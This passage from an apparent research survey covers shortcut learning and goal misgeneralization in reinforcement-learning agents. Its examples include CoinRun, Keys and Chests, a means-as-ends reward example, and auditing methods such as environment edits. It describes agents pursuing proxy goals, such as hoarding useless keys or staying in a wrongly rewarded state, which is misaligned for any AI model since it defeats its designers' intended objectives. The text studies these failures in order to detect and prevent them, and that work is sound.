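A network can even prefer the less reliable of two features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained networks to sort generated data with two features into two classes. One feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time. The other did so 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in the input. The networks relied on the larger feature much more than the best possible classifier would.

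For two equally common classes, a feature that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits about the class, and one that is right 85% of the time carries 0.39. An auditor ranking features by this measure would therefore put the 90% feature first, even though the 85% feature is more available.

The result also held for images in which the colours of a circle and a square indicated the class. A standard image network relied more on the circle's colour than the square's when the circle took up more pixels, even if its colour was less reliable. Purely linear networks showed little of this preference, a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

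*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the true label increased. But in data with two shortcuts, the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

These experiments used classifiers, not agents, but their results are consistent with research on agents. Cheese on a Dish found that adding copies of the dish to an agent's input made the agent more likely to pursue the dish. Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. An auditor could therefore record the size and visibility of each suspicious feature in the agent's input, alongside its correlation with reward. No one seems to have tested whether these measurements predict which proxy an agent learns.

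### Keys that the agent needs

In Keys and Chests, the proxy really does help the agent earn reward. Each chest takes one key, so with k keys and c chests in a level, the agent can open at most

$$\min(k,c)$$

chests. In a normal level, with 3 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest. With the numbers reversed, the last seven keys are worthless, but agents tend to collect them anyway.

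A test for spurious features asks whether changing the feature changes the reward. Keys pass, because removing one from a normal level means one chest fewer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe features like this with two probabilities. For a feature X with value x and an outcome Y with value y, they are

$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y_{X\neq x}\neq y\mid X=x,\,Y=y\big)$$

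$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y_{X=x}=y\mid X\neq x,\,Y\neq y\big)$$

where the subscript on Y means that someone has set the feature to that value. PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that the outcome would change without the feature. PS, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that adding the feature would produce the outcome. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, since changing it doesn't change whether the review is positive. The word "not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency. Holding a key is similar: a chest never opens without one, but a key does nothing for an agent that isn't at a chest.

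The usual remedies suit irrelevant features better than necessary ones. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a language model's internal representation made the model much worse at its task. An agent that couldn't perceive keys would also do badly, so the designer has to keep the keys and add levels where they are plentiful. An auditor can see that such levels are needed by checking the list of things that never vary, since keys are scarcer than chests in every training level.

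Testing for over-reliance on a necessary feature is also difficult, because the tester has to change something else. Joshi and colleagues tested whether models assume that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. On two test sets of pairs where this assumption is wrong, the same model scored 56.2% and 93.6%. The harder set used grammar that was rare in training, so some of the errors probably had nothing to do with shared words.

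The same doubt applies to Keys and Chests. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner, and Langosco and colleagues saw their agent occasionally spend the rest of an episode trying to reach those displayed keys. Levels with many keys probably produced longer rows of collected keys than the agent had seen in training. Some of the lost reward may therefore reflect confusion about the display, which is closer to incompetence than to a wrong goal.

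Collecting too many keys mostly wastes time, but overvaluing something useful can do much more harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent waits in a common state, where it gains nothing and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When it leaves, it enters an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. It can stay there or move on to a final state, where it gains M points before returning to the common state.

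Let M be 100 and ε be 0.001. A full cycle takes 1,002 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.1 per step. Suppose a faulty reward function gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1 because that state leads to something good. Under this function, staying there earns 5 points per step, while completing cycles still earns only about 0.1, so the best policy is to stay there forever. Under the true reward function, that policy loses 1 point per step, which is the worst average possible.

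The reward function is wrong in Marklund and colleagues' example, but in Keys and Chests it is right and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. The large loss in their example also depends on a useful state that the agent can occupy indefinitely and a rewarding one that it can rarely revisit. A maze in Keys and Chests has a limited number of keys, so an agent that overvalues them eventually runs out of keys to collect.

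### False alarms

Most features that predict reward are harmless, and some of the harmless ones get the highest scores. Suppose an agent in CoinRun always takes the shortest route to the coin. When it is d steps from the coin, its discounted future reward is about 10 × 0.999ᵈ. Its distance from the coin therefore determines this reward and explains 100% of its entropy, the maximum possible. But an agent has to get near the coin to collect it, so this correlation follows from the intended goal.

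Placing coins at random lets us distinguish this false alarm from the real problem, just as it lets us distinguish touching the coin from being in the last column.

Another check is to write a script that pursues only the suspicious feature and measure the reward it earns on the training levels. A script that runs right earns nearly the full reward, so an agent could learn to do the same, but one that approaches the coin and waits beside it earns nothing, so training would discourage that behaviour. The result is less clear in Keys and Chests, where a script that only collects keys would earn part of the reward by opening any chests it ran into. Langosco and colleagues describe their agent as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", a mixture that a script for a single feature would miss.

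Nearness to the coin can become a problem if designers learn the reward function from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues note that when people compare two short clips, they often prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. A common learning method assumes that only the rewards within the clips affect their choice. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by how promising the next position is, this method learns the value of each position instead of its reward, up to a constant. If a reward function learned this way gave each position in CoinRun its value as a reward, waiting beside the coin would earn almost 10 points at every step, while collecting the coin would end the episode.

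### Whether every predictive feature is suspect

Language researchers disagree about which correlations in a dataset are real problems. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest position, that in tasks that require understanding language, any correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious. For example, the word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negative or sarcastic one. If a model can predict the answer from that word alone, the dataset doesn't fully test understanding.

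They also show how such correlations arise. Suppose that positive and negative examples containing a word would be equally common, but the people who write the data reject a share r of the negative ones. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If writers reject half of the negative examples that contain "amazing", 67% of the remaining examples with that word are positive. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this bias, but it makes small biases easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in a dataset of sentence pairs, with a strict correction for the number of tests. With two equally common labels, their criterion would flag a word that appears 100 times if about 75% of its examples have the same label. It would flag a word that appears 10,000 times if 52.5% do.

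Models had learned some of these biases. When the researchers gave a trained model a single word as input, the words most strongly tied to a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the words least tied to it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlation is the wrong criterion for deciding whether a feature is spurious. If reviewers happen to like pizza, then "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with a positive review. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Only the correlation with "pizza" is therefore spurious in the causal sense, even though the two correlations can be equally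 strong.

A feature can also matter without correlating with the label. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones use a negation, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it, because the sentiment is again an exclusive-or of the two. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every feature will correlate with the label to some extent, and that deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task.

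Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to balancing every word. In their example, a training set has four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once under each label, but a model could memorize the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn. They also think some correlations are worth keeping, because readers need default assumptions when the context is incomplete.

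For level generators, Eisenstein's position is more useful. Touching the coin predicts the reward in CoinRun all by itself, so under the strict rule the intended goal would be suspect, even though the designer wrote the reward function and knows that the goal is correct. The strict rule fits games such as Plunder better, where the agent has to compare the colour of a ship with the colour of a target. It is a fault if the ship's colour alone predicts whether to fire.

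### What an edit can settle

An observed correlation can even suggest the wrong direction for an effect. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who reserve an aggressive treatment for patients they sense are severely ill. Suppose that half of all patients are severe cases, and that the treatment raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% for severe cases and from 80% to 90% for mild ones. If doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated patients. Yet 70% of all patients would recover if everyone were treated, and 55% if no one were. Recorded episodes carry the same risk, because the agent's policy determines which actions it takes in which situations.

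An edit avoids this by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) applies this idea to robots that learn from corrections. If a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The robot can't tell which of these changes the person wanted. The researchers instead replayed the same arm movement and edited the scene until the movement was acceptable. Nothing but an object had moved, so that object had to be the reason for the edit.

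In one test, a robot arm had to avoid a laptop that stood next to an irrelevant cup. After learning from corrections to the arm, every model penalized the area around both objects. After edits that moved the laptop away, one model learned to avoid only the laptop. Two others penalized too wide an area, and an older method couldn't connect the penalty to the laptop at all. A good edit therefore helps only if the learner can represent what the edit changed. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear how ordinary users would do.

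For level generators, an auditor can make the same edit in two ways that answer different questions. Replaying a recorded sequence of actions in an edited level shows what the reward depends on. Letting the trained agent act in the edited level shows what the agent pursues. For agents trained on the original levels, the results differ from feature to feature:

| Feature | Does the reward depend on it? | Does the agent pursue it? |
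|---|---|---|
| Coin in CoinRun | Yes | Barely |
| Right-hand end in CoinRun | No | Yes |
| Keys in Keys and Chests | Yes, while chests outnumber keys | Yes, even when it has enough |

All three features correlate with the reward during training. Replays alone would flag the right-hand end but not the keys, because removing a key from a normal level does reduce the reward.

Designers who add edited levels to the training set should avoid creating the opposite correlation. Gardner and colleagues show how this can happen with labels. If 80% of the examples with a certain word are positive and editors reverse every label while keeping the word, only 20% of the edited examples are positive. If they reverse half of the labels, the share is 50% and the word no longer predicts the label. In a set of yes-or-no questions where edits reversed the answer a little under half the time for a typical word,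 almost all the words stopped predicting the answer. A set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label showed no visible improvement. Similarly, a designer who moved CoinRun's coins only to the left half of the level would replace one confound with another.
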